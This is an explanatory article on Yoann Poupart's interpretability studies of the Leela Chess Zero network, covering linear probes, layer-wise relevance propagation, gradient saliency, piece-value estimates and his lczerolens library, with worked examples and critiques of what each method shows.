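# Yoann Poupart's probing and attribution studies of chess-playing neural networks

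## The chess engine, the researcher and the methods

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or lc0) is an open-source chess engine. It began as a public reproduction of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and like AlphaZero it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Yoann Poupart, a French PhD student in artificial intelligence, studies what that network represents. His work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. The network is hard to explain because nobody wrote its rules. Training set its millions of internal weights, and a chess player can't tell from reading them why the engine chooses one move over another.

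### Poupart's background and the choice of chess

Poupart came to the subject from physics. A CV Poupart posted in early 2024 lists a master's degree in complex systems from the ENS de Lyon (2022), most of a year as a machine-learning engineer at the software company Esker and, from October 2023, a visiting research position at the Fraunhofer HHI institute in Berlin. Poupart was already working there on interpreting planning in models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial, error and reward. Papers from 2025 give Poupart's affiliation as LIP6, the computer science laboratory of Sorbonne University in Paris. Poupart's doctorate is on systems in which several reinforcement-learning agents learn together.

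Poupart's motive is AI safety. In the blog post *My Approach to AI Safety* (November 2023), Poupart wrote that interpretability will be the best tool for monitoring and controlling AI systems, and announced a plan to work on it through both research and business. In *About me*, Poupart names misuse as the main worry about AI and says that safety is falling further behind capabilities. Poupart still intends to pursue the business part of the plan and hopes to become a full-time entrepreneur in September 2027.

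In the doctoral proposal *Interpretability for Multi-Agent Systems Safety*, Poupart and Maudet argue that a model's internals carry the information behind its predictions, so an overseer who could read them could monitor several agents at once and automate much of the monitoring. They also identify a gap in the research on game-playing agents, which examines the network but not the search, even though most of the planning comes from the search.

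That argument does not depend on chess, and the reasons for choosing the game are partly practical. The Leela project has published an unusual number of networks, which vary in design, size and stage of training. Poupart's draft *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) calls the project "a true drosophila" for researchers in explainable AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Chess also has established terms for many concepts, and some are easy to test. A short program can work out whether a queen is attacked, for example, so a researcher can check a claim about the network against the rules of the game, which is seldom possible with a claim about a language model. The engine also plays far better than any human, so its network may contain ideas that no player has named.

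All the methods that Poupart applies to Leela analyse a trained network without redesigning it. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) defend this approach, which they call "direct interpretability", in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the alternative, building models simple enough to understand from the start, scales badly to complex tasks and often reduces performance. They also acknowledge that there is no ground truth against which to check an explanation of a trained network, that some published explanations have turned out to be illusions, and that the numbers these methods produce often have little predictive power. These limitations apply to Poupart's own chess work too.

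### What goes into the network and what comes out

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) describes the network's input as 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers, like the colour channels of an image. The first 104 planes hold the current board and the seven before it, at 13 planes per board. Six of the 13 mark the pieces of the side to move, one plane per type of piece, with a 1 on each square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Six more do the same for the opponent, and the thirteenth flags a repeated position. The remaining eight planes each have the same value on all 64 squares and hold information about the whole game, such as castling rights, the colour of the side to move and the half-move count for the fifty-move rule. The input contains 7,168 numbers, most of them zero.

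The piece planes separate the side to move from its opponent, not White from Black. When Black is to move, the encoding flips the board top to bottom, so the side to move always advances up the board and a black king on e8 appears on e1. Anyone drawing the network's internal values on a real chessboard has to undo the flip first. The sample code on PyPI's *lczerolens* page, which documents an early version of Poupart's library for analysing Leela, undoes the flip in a separate step whenever Black is to move.

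The network has three outputs. The largest is the policy, a list of 1,858 scores, one for each move that could occur in any position. On an empty board, a queen has 1,456 moves and a knight has 336, summed over all 64 starting squares. These 1,792 moves also cover the other pieces, since rooks, bishops, kings and pawns all move along lines that a queen can follow. The remaining 66 entries are for promotions. A pawn can reach the final rank in 22 ways (8 straight ahead, 14 by capture), and each way needs separate entries for promotion to a queen, rook and bishop. The ordinary move entry stands for promotion to a knight, Leela's default. Promotion always happens on the eighth rank because of the flip.

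The second output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The engine multiplies each probability by a reward and adds the results to get a single value. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a position with a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing has a value of 0.3. Changing the rewards changes the engine's style. For example, a higher reward for draws makes it favour them more. The third output estimates how many moves remain in the game, and the engine can use it to aim for shorter games.

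### The network and the search

A single pass through the network produces all three outputs, and the network could play chess on that basis alone, by choosing the legal move with the highest policy score. The engine normally does more. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines of play one step at a time and consults the network whenever it reaches a new position. At each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

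U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here *Q* is the current estimate of the move's value, *P* is the network's policy score for it, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves *b* from the same position, and *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the search favors exploration. Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position. A move with a policy score of 0.4 and 50 visits gets a bonus of about 0.08*c* added to its estimated value. A move with a policy score of 0.1 that the search has never tried gets a bonus of 1.0*c*. So the network's policy scores determine where the search looks early on, and their influence on any one move fades as visits to that move accumulate.

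During training, a frozen copy of the network plays games against itself with the help of the search. The network then learns to predict, from the position alone, which moves the search favoured and who won the game. Some of what the search finds is therefore compressed into the network, which is why it makes sense to look for traces of planning there. An analysis of the network's internals explains only its initial assessment of a position. The engine's eventual move may not match that assessment, because the search examines thousands of further positions first.

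### Convolutional networks and transformers

Leela's networks have a shared body that processes the position and separate "heads" that produce the outputs. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page contrasts this design with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which used two unconnected networks. Leela's shared body has changed a great deal over the years.

The older networks have a convolutional body. Each layer recomputes the numbers for a square from those of the square and its neighbours, so detailed information about a distant rook takes several layers to cross the board. The layers are grouped into residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Leela's version also has "squeeze-and-excitation" units, which summarise each channel over the whole board and use the summary to strengthen or weaken that channel.

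The newer networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Leela's transformer processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes the tokens of a text. Its attention heads let any square draw directly on information from any other, however far apart they are. In the look-ahead draft, Poupart notes that many of these heads link squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves, such as a bishop's diagonals. Transformers were adopted late in chess because they had trouble learning basic features of the board and needed more computation than convolutional networks. The draft discusses a transformer that represents each square with 768 numbers and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each.

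Poupart's 2024 paper is about convolutional networks, while the draft is about a transformer. Both types of network play chess from the same kind of input, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Activations, concepts and the methods

For each position, every layer of the network computes a set of numbers called activations. A convolutional layer with 128 channels, for example, computes 128 of them for each square, or 8,192 for the board. Later layers receive only these numbers from that layer, so if the network detects that a queen is in danger, that information must be somewhere in the activations.

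Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a concept, meaning a property of the position that a person can name, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and need not show up in any single number. For example, if a layer has only two numbers, and the first tends to be high and the second low whenever the queen is attacked, then the first minus the second measures the concept, and the direction is (1, −1). A real layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the idea is the same. The researcher looks for a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that w · h + b is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, where *h* is the vector of activations. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that AlphaZero's network represents traditional concepts such as attacks and material advantage in roughly this linear way, and Poupart builds on their result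 for Leela. For concepts that nobody has tested, linear representation remains an assumption.

A linear probe tests whether a concept chosen in advance can be read linearly from the activations, one concept at a time. The researcher labels many positions according to whether the concept is present, fits the probe's weights *w* and bias *b* to the activations, and measures how well the probe predicts the labels of positions not used for fitting.

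Attribution methods try to identify which parts of the input are responsible for a particular output, such as a high score for a knight move. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Poupart has written most about, starts from that score and works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs until every square of the board has a share. The result is a heatmap over the chessboard.

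Both methods require a person to decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. The researcher then looks for what the positions that most activate a feature have in common. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, though some features may not match anything a chess player would recognise. Poupart's variant, the contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE), trains on pairs of good and worse continuations from the same position, in the hope of isolating the features that distinguish one plan from another.

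### The work in order, and the library behind it

The chess work and its immediate predecessor fall mostly within a single year. Poupart's index page *Tagged #XAI* gives the dates of the blog articles and the 2024 paper.

- **16 January 2024:** a blog article explains LRP, with an AlphaZero-style network that plays Othello as its example.
- **9 February 2024:** the date of version 0.1.0 of lczerolens, Poupart's Python library for Leela networks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *lczerolens* record.
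- **29 February 2024:** a side project trains the language model GPT-2 to predict moves from games that the engine Stockfish played against itself.
- **5 June 2024:** the CSAE paper appears, with experiments on Leela, trained autoencoders and code.
- **29 December 2024:** a draft article discusses a study by Erik Jenner and colleagues of look-ahead in Leela and sets out to reproduce it with lczerolens. The sections meant for the reproduction are still empty.
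- **2026:** lczerolens reaches version 0.4.0.

The CSAE paper reports measurements on Leela in enough detail for others to dispute them. The LRP article is a tutorial, and the look-ahead draft mainly explains other people's findings.

The lczerolens library connects most of this work. According to its documentation, it is meant to provide tools for analysing Leela networks in PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks. Leela's own software is built for playing, so a researcher who wants to see the activations must first convert the network file, encode positions as the 112 planes and translate the 1,858 scores back into moves. The library handles these steps and also loads Maia, a family of networks built to play like humans of a given strength.

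The scope of lczerolens has changed. Version 0.2.0 included a tool for LRP heatmaps. The later project description calls the library "framework-agnostic" and refers users to general interpretability packages for the methods themselves, although the code example meant to show this still reads "TODO". One of those packages is Poupart's own TDHook, which Poupart (2025) describes as working with any PyTorch model and offering more than 25 ready-made methods, including attribution and probing. The lczerolens front page also changed, from "Interpretability for lc0 networks" in version 0.3.0 to "lc0 interoperability and chess-decision analysis" in the newest version.

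lczerolens is very nearly a one-person project. Ecosyste.ms counted 33 reported issues, all of them opened by Poupart, and 65 proposed code changes, of which Poupart wrote 62. Few outsiders, in other words, have had a hand in checking the code.

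## Testing for named concepts with linear probes

A linear probe requires labelled positions and a standard statistical fit. lczerolens produces the labelled positions with short pieces of chess code. The fit is the easy part, and most mistakes come from the labels or from reading too much into a high score.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose the concept is "an enemy piece attacks the queen of the side to move". The researcher runs a rule over several thousand positions to get a label *c* for each, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and saves the activations *h* of one chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe converts *h* into a probability:

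p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a layer has only two activations, with weights *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −0.5, a position with *h* = (3, 1) gives 1.5 before the sigmoid and a probability of 0.82 after it. A position with *h* = (1, 2) gives −1.5 before and 0.18 after.

Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until the probabilities agree with the labels. In a post about image models, Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, minimise a loss with two parts:

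L = BCE(p, c) + λ‖w‖

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p). It grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label. For a probability p of 0.82, it is 0.20 if the label is 1 and 1.70 if the label is 0. The second part penalises large weights, with strength λ. This limits overfitting, since a probe trained on a layer with thousands of activations can fit chance patterns in the sample.

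The researcher then scores the probe on positions not used to train it. For yes-or-no concepts, lczerolens computes accuracy (the share of correct answers), precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct), recall (the share of true cases that the probe detects) and F1, which combines precision and recall. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how these scores vary through the network.

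A probe's score can rise from layer to layer because the network rearranges information about the position into a form that a simple linear probe can extract. The rise does not mean that the network has added information. The input already contains everything about the position, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a layer can lose information but cannot create it.

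### The concepts coded in lczerolens

The library defines six chess concepts, which lczerolens already had under slightly longer names in version 0.2.0. The opening 1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4 Nc6 illustrates how they work. It is White's move, and Black's knight on c6 attacks White's queen on d4.

| Concept | Label | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HasPiece("Q") | 1 if the side to move has a queen | 1 |
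| HasThreat("Q") | 1 if an enemy piece attacks a queen of the side to move | 1 |
| HasMateThreat | 1 if the side to move has a legal move that gives checkmate | 0 |
| HasMaterialAdvantage | 1 if the side to move has more material | 0 |
| BestLegalMove | the number of the legal move with the highest policy score | depends on the network |
| PieceBestLegalMove("Q") | 1 if a white queen makes that move | 1 if the network prefers a queen move |

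In HasPiece and HasThreat, a capital letter stands for a piece of the side to move and a lowercase letter for one of the opponent's. A switch called "relative" makes them stand for White's and Black's pieces instead. To compute HasThreat("Q") in the example, the code finds that White is to move, looks up the squares of White's queens, and checks whether Black attacks any of them. The knight does, so the label is 1. If it were Black's turn in the same position, the attack on White's queen would count under HasThreat("q") instead.

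HasMaterialAdvantage counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5, a queen as 9 and a king as 0. Each side in the example has 38 points, so the label is 0. The library can also combine yes-or-no concepts with "and" or "or", for example to find positions where the side to move is ahead in material but has its queen under attack.

### Limits of the labels

HasThreat doesn't account for defenders. In the example, White's queen attacks the pawns on a7, d7 and g7, so HasThreat("p") is 1. But Black defends all three, and White would lose the queen for a pawn by taking any of them, so chess players wouldn't call these attacks threats. A probe that scores well on HasThreat has therefore detected attacks, whether or not they are dangerous.

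The choice of letter also changes what the concept means. HasThreat("Q") describes a queen that can still move away, while HasThreat("q") usually describes one that the side to move can capture at once. HasThreat("K") means that the side to move is in check. HasThreat("k") can never be 1 in a legal position, because players may not end a turn with their own king attacked, so a probe for it would reach 100% accuracy by always predicting 0.

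HasMateThreat has a misleading name. In lczerolens the label is 1 when the side to move can mate immediately, but players normally say that a side threatens mate when it would mate next move if the opponent did nothing. McGrath and colleagues use the same name for a label that is true when the *opponent* could mate in one, so scores for the two labels are not comparable.

The labels for the two move concepts come from the network itself. A probe for BestLegalMove measures how early the network's final preference becomes readable in its layers, and the preferred move may be a bad one. PieceBestLegalMove also lacks the "relative" switch. PieceBestLegalMove("N") checks for a white knight, so every position with Black to move gets a 0, even when the network's preferred move is a knight move. But the network's input shows the board from the mover's side, so a probe fitted to a mixture of positions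 would partly be detecting whose turn it is. Using only positions with White to move avoids this problem.

A linear probe can detect some concepts from the input alone, without anything the network computes. For HasPiece("Q"), it needs only a weight of 1 on each of the 64 squares of the input plane for the mover's queens and a bias of *b* = −0.5, so that the sum is positive exactly when there is a queen. HasMaterialAdvantage works the same way, with the piece values as weights and their negatives for the opponent's pieces. HasThreat is a much better test of what the network computes, because whether a rook attacks a queen depends jointly on where both pieces stand and what stands between them, which a linear probe on the input cannot capture.

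A concept's frequency can also inflate a probe's score. If 97 of 100 positions contain a pawn of the side to move, a probe that always answers yes has 97% accuracy and an F1 of about 0.985. If the queen is under attack in 8 of 100 positions, always answering no gives 92% accuracy but zero recall. McGrath and colleagues dealt with this by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples and reporting twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0 for a constant guess and 1 for a perfect probe.

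### Poupart's own probing results

Poupart does not seem to have published any scores for these six concepts on a Leela network, though the tools to produce them exist. An early version of lczerolens had a "ProbingLens" class that ran a set of probes over a position or a dataset, and the library's *Features* page links to a demonstration notebook called "Probe Concepts". Poupart's newer library, TDHook, also has lessons on linear probing. According to its *Tutorials* page, one reproduces published probe results for Othello-GPT, a network that plays Othello, but the two chess tutorials cover other methods.

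Poupart's published probe results are for images of fruit and vegetables. Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues trained one probe for each concept at each layer of CLIP, a model that processes images and text, using 2,579 training images and 336 test images. The probes detected colours such as red and yellow about equally well at every layer, but detected "sphere" and "stem" better in later layers. The researchers then altered a picture of a lemon in tiny steps until CLIP classified it as a tomato. In layer 11, the output of the "ovaloid" probe fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose, while in layers 0 and 6 the output of the "sphere" probe hardly changed.

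The authors call the results preliminary and are "not totally confident" that the probes measure the concepts. They write that the late appearance of "sphere" might come from the labelling. They also give "pulp" as an example of a concept that is hard to separate from others, because in their dataset it means little more than "orange or lemon". A probe for pulp could therefore succeed by recognising the two fruits. Chess has many such pairs. For example, a queen under attack in the opening tends to come with particular arrangements of pawns.

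### Controls, and the evidence from AlphaZero

In the draft *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, Poupart warns against using a more powerful probe to raise a low score. Such a probe, for example a small neural network, can pick up correlations in the data that the chess network does not represent. The draft recommends two safeguards. One is a control task, in which the probe is trained on labels unrelated to the concept. If it learns those too, its success on the concept is weak evidence that the chess network represents that concept. The other is to fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights.

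Poupart has not yet written his own reproduction, so the best evidence that such probes can find threats in a network like Leela's comes from AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and fitted probes at all 20 layers of the network, and at many points during its training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and they kept the probes simple with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. As controls, they also fitted probes on the raw input and probes trained to predict random numbers.

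Scores for check and for queen captures rose over the first few layers. This fits the network's convolutional design, which lets it detect a capture by a neighbouring piece before one by a distant bishop. The score for a mate threat by the opponent kept rising throughout the network, and the authors conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead without any search. After ten layers, a probe explained more than 75% of the variation in the overall evaluation of another engine, Stockfish 8, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps.

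Stockfish's general "threats" score, which also weighs how serious each threat is, was fairly hard to predict. In the trained network, its probe score peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use the information and discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer would have missed this peak. A linear formula can compute the difference in material from the input, yet the probes could predict it only after the network was trained. This is probably because the formula needs several hundred non-zero weights and the penalty limited the probes to a few, so a low score may be due to the probe and not to the network.

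McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished queen exchange because Stockfish's search will play it out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that merely accompanies it. Testing on unseen positions doesn't help if the two also occur together there. One way to separate them is to test on a different kind of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tests for six concepts in 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. It reports brittle results and suggests that chess networks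 may be memorising patterns instead of learning principles. Nothing in lczerolens' labelling code depends on the standard starting position, so the same check would be easy to run on HasThreat.

### Accuracy and importance

A probe can detect exactly the right concept without showing how much the network relies on it. Pálsson and Björnsson have studied this with Stockfish, whose recent versions use a small neural network. Their first study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), used probes and other methods to examine what the network had learned, and found that the network can detect certain threats without search. A year later, they tested the probes themselves in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*.

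They picked six concepts and retrained the network once for each, leaving out every training position that contained the concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and they used its loss of playing strength to measure the concept's importance. The version trained without positions where only one side had a queen lost 31.6 Elo points. The loss was 21.7 points for an advantage in bishop pairs and 10.0 for an advantage in knight pairs. The version trained without a deliberately pointless concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, lost 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

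Probe accuracy followed importance only loosely, with a correlation of 0.69 for linear probes. Probes detected bishop pairs and knight pairs with almost the same accuracy, although one mattered about twice as much as the other. The drop in accuracy when the network had never seen the concept in training was a better guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. Six concepts are very few for a correlation, and removing positions from training also removes whatever else those positions have in common, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the example of the two pairs is harder to dismiss.

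Two further findings bear on Poupart's advice. Subtracting the score of an untrained network did not improve the prediction of importance. The control is still worth keeping because it is meant to show whether training made the concept readable, and a network can make a concept readable without depending on it. The second finding favours more powerful probes. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a board into 32 numbers and rebuild it. As training went on, the linear probe got worse at reading from those numbers whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt boards showed that the information was there. A neural-network probe kept reading it correctly. It is probably best to use both kinds of probe, with controls, because simple probes can miss information and complex ones can find information that is not there.

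### Probing for future moves

The concepts so far describe the current position, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues probed for a future move, the one Leela's side will play after the opponent's reply. Poupart's draft explains their study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. The probe has to predict h4 from the network's activations on the starting position.

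It is a bilinear probe, not a linear one, and combines the transformer's activations for two squares at a time:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here *t*₁ is the square where the first move ends (g6), *y* is a candidate for the square where the third move ends, *U* and *V* are fitted matrices, and *c* is a constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct square in 92% of cases. On a network with random weights it was correct in 15%, so most of its accuracy must have come from what the trained network had learned.

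The 92% applies to a selected set of positions. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the main Leela network solved and a weaker one could not. This selection is reasonable because a network that misses the solution can't be expected to represent its third move. But the figure doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The paper's results are weaker in the rest.

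Besides the probe, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activations with those from a slightly altered position and measures how the output changes. On average, replacing the activations on the third move's square in layer 10 would cut a 50% probability of a correct move to about 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role was much smaller. So the network uses what it stores on the third move's square, at least in these puzzles.

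In the draft, Poupart called the mechanism "still fuzzy", particularly on whether the network considers more than one line of play. Cruz (2025) reports evidence that it does in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, and finds that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this distance varies greatly by position. According to its subtitle, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes learned priors overriding look-ahead. That study examines the same Leela network in its original form, which takes in the game's seven preceding positions, whereas Jenner and colleagues used a variant they had fine-tuned.

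### Changing a concept instead of reading it

A linear probe also gives a direction in activation space, and a researcher can push the activations along it and observe the output. If the direction encodes the concept, the network should behave as though the concept had changed. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tries this on another chess transformer with absolute pins, where a piece may not move because doing so would expose its king.

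In the first tests, a linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines (the raw board, an untrained network and random labels), and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of the position. As a control, the researchers repeated the push along a direction for a broader concept, a king standing in line with a long-range piece, whether or not there was a pin. This direction was almost at right angles to the pin direction, yet a push of the same size had a larger effect. Pushing along the pin direction also rarely changed the network's recommended move, and it had the most effect at a different layer from the one where the probe worked best.

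A probe for HasThreat on Leela might also pass every control in Poupart's draft and still have found a direction that plays little part in choosing moves. To rule that out, a researcher would have to shift the activations along the HasThreat("Q") direction, check whether the network becomes more likely to move its queen to safety, and compare the effect with that of a placebo concept such as "the queen stands in the centre".

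## Tracing a decision back to the board with relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one of the network's outputs rather than from a named concept. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to explain image classifiers, for which it produces a heatmap over pixels instead of the squares of a board.

### How relevance moves backwards

The network first evaluates the position as usual, while the software records every activation. The researcher then picks one output to explain, such as the policy score of a knight move. In Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to implementing layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the chosen output gets a relevance equal to its value and all other outputs get zero.

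Relevance then moves back one layer at a time. If a neuron *k* has relevance R_k, each neuron *j* that feeds into it receives a share:

R_j = Σ_k [a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + ε)] R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron *j* and w_jk is the weight of its connection to *k*, so a_j w_jk is what *j* contributed to *k*. The denominator adds up the contributions from all the neurons that feed into *k*. Neuron *j* usually feeds into many others, and the outer sum adds up its shares from all of them. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero.

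For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.25, no bias and ε = 0 receives contributions of 1 and −0.25, so its output is 0.75. If its relevance is also 0.75, the first input receives (1 / 0.75) × 0.75 = 1 and the second receives (−0.25 / 0.75) × 0.75 = −0.25. A positive share means that the input raised the output, and a negative share means that it lowered it. In a heatmap for a knight move, a negative value on a pawn therefore means that the pawn lowered the score of that move, though the pawn may still be good for its side.

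The two shares add up to 0.75, which is all of the neuron's relevance. If every layer conserves the total in this way, the relevance on the board adds up to the output being explained. Exact conservation requires ε to be zero and the neurons to have no biases. With ε = 0.25, the shares in the example become 0.75 and −0.1875, and a quarter of the relevance disappears. A bias also changes the total, because it adds to a neuron's output but its share of the relevance isn't assigned to any input.

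The procedure assigns a relevance score to each of the 7,168 inputs. A chessboard has only 64 squares, so the user has to choose one plane or add several together to display the scores on it. The sample code on PyPI's *lczerolens* page draws plane 0, which holds only the pawns of the side to move. The formula gives zero relevance to any input that is itself zero, because a_j is in the numerator. An empty square therefore gets no relevance on the piece planes, even if a rook move works only because the file is open. Some special rules for the first layer avoid this.

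### From Othello to chess

Poupart's January 2024 article explains layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) using an AlphaZero-style network that plays Othello. According to the summary on *Tagged #XAI*, LRP needs only one backward pass, much like deconvolution, an older technique for visualising image networks. Othello is a convenient first example because its discs differ only in colour. In chess, a square's relevance is split across input planes for each side's six piece types, on the current board and the seven before it.

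lczerolens version 0.2.0 made the method available for Leela through a class named LrpLens, which takes a board and returns a heatmap. Users can supply their own propagation rules and choose to treat the softmax function as linear. Poupart does not seem to have published any chess findings obtained with LrpLens, and the library's later chess examples use a different method.

### Estimating what the pieces are worth

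That change of method affects the most interesting example, lczerolens' *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP*, which computes gradients instead of running LRP, despite its title. The code calls Saliency, a gradient tool from Poupart's TDHook library. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly.

Multiplying gradients by inputs can give the same result as LRP. In the worked example, the gradients are the weights, 0.5 and −0.25, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 1 and −0.25, the same shares as before. According to DEEL's *Gradient ⊙ Input*, a documentation page from a research project on explainable AI, this product matches LRP with the ε rule under certain conditions, including zero biases. The match is not exact for Leela's convolutional networks because they have biases and their squeeze-and-excitation units multiply signals together.

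The notebook samples 512 positions from the lczero-planning/boards dataset and runs a strong network, 256x19-4508, and a weak one, 256x19-1876, on them. The output to explain is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. For each position, the code takes the gradient of this number with respect to the 12 planes that show the current pieces, ignores the empty squares, and averages over the pieces of each type. It then averages over all the positions in which that type appears, subtracts the opponent's figure from the mover's, and divides by the result for pawns. For example, if the difference were 0.12 for knights and 0.04 for pawns, a knight would be worth three pawns.

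| Piece | Textbook value | Strong network | Weak network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knight | 3 | 1.20 | 2.87 |
| Bishop | 3 | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| Rook | 5 | 1.77 | 4.45 |
| Queen | 9 | 1.65 | 6.68 |
| King | – | −0.04 | 0.12 |

The weak network's figures are surprisingly close to the textbook values, which lczerolens also uses for its material-advantage label. Its knight and bishop are within 5% of the textbook 3, its rook is 11% too low and its queen is 26% too low. The strong network's figures differ greatly from the textbook values, with a bishop worth about as much as a pawn and a queen worth less than a rook.

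The figures can't be exchange values, because an engine that assigned a higher value to a rook than to a queen would give up its queen for a rook and play weakly. They therefore don't show that the strong network has stopped counting material and evaluates positions by subtler features. The figures could be so low for several reasons.

One problem with gradients is that they describe the effects of tiny changes. Raising a queen's input from 1 to 1.01 can have quite a different effect from removing the queen, which changes the input from 1 to 0. The piece planes contain only zeros and ones during training, so training doesn't teach the network to respond sensibly to values in between.

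Another possible reason is that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. For a simple sigmoid output, the slope is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Positions with a nearly certain predicted outcome therefore contribute very little to the average, and a strong network probably gives more of these predictions. The code also leaves out the gradients on the seven earlier boards, where most of the same pieces appear. A captured queen would eventually be missing from those boards too.

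Dividing by the pawn's figure also makes the comparison ambiguous, since all the other values shrink if the strong network is merely more sensitive to pawns. Because of the division, the table would also be identical if every gradient had the opposite sign. The notebook gives no margins of error and tests none of these explanations, so the contrast between the two networks is worth investigating but does not yet show how they value pieces.

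### Heatmaps of a mate in two

Poupart applied the same gradient method to single positions in the 2025 paper on TDHook. The example uses maia-1900, a small convolutional network from the Maia family, and a position where Black mates in two: the rook checks on e1, the king goes to a2, and the rook mates on a1, protected by the bishop. In the map for the best move, the rook and bishop have positive values and White's king has a negative one. Poupart reads this as reflecting the mating sequence. In the map for the probability of winning, White's queen has a high positive value. Poupart's explanation is that Black's knight can capture it.

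These readings are plausible, but Poupart already knew the solution. A map that marks a rook, a bishop and a king would fit many other attacks just as well. Poupart acknowledges that the "predictive power of the saliency is limited" and claims only that it gives basic insights. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* reaches a similarly modest conclusion for the board game Breakthrough, that the more applicable saliency methods give insights into the importance of different pieces.

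A companion notebook, tdhook's *Chess Value Saliency*, runs the weaker network maia-1100 on a position with the same mate. Its preferred move is to take the queen with the knight, and it gives Black a 54% chance of winning, 12% of drawing and 34% of losing. The notebook describes its maps as showing which squares matter most to the prediction, but the code draws only plane 1, which in Leela's encoding holds the knights of the side to move. The map therefore omits White's queen, which makes the capture attractive, as well as the rook and the bishop, because they are on other planes. It shows how the output would respond to slightly raising or lowering the knight value on each square, including empty ones.

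### How the choice of rule changes the map

Running LRP itself would avoid some problems with gradients, but it would require choosing among several rules, of which the formula above is only one. The γ rule replaces each positive weight *w* with (1 + γ)*w* before dividing up the relevance, which gives positive contributions extra weight. An extreme version ignores negative contributions altogether. All of these rules conserve the total in the worked example.

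The rules can also disagree about two networks that compute the same thing. The neuron in the example computes 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂. An equivalent network could first compute h₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and then subtract half of h₂ from h₁. For inputs of 2 and 1 the output is 0.75 either way, but the shares are not always the same:

| Rule | Shares in the single neuron | Shares in the equivalent network |
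| --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0 | 1.00 and −0.25 | 1.00 and −0.25 |
| γ = 1 | 0.86 and −0.11 | 0.75 and 0.00 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.75 and 0.00 | 0.60 and 0.15 |

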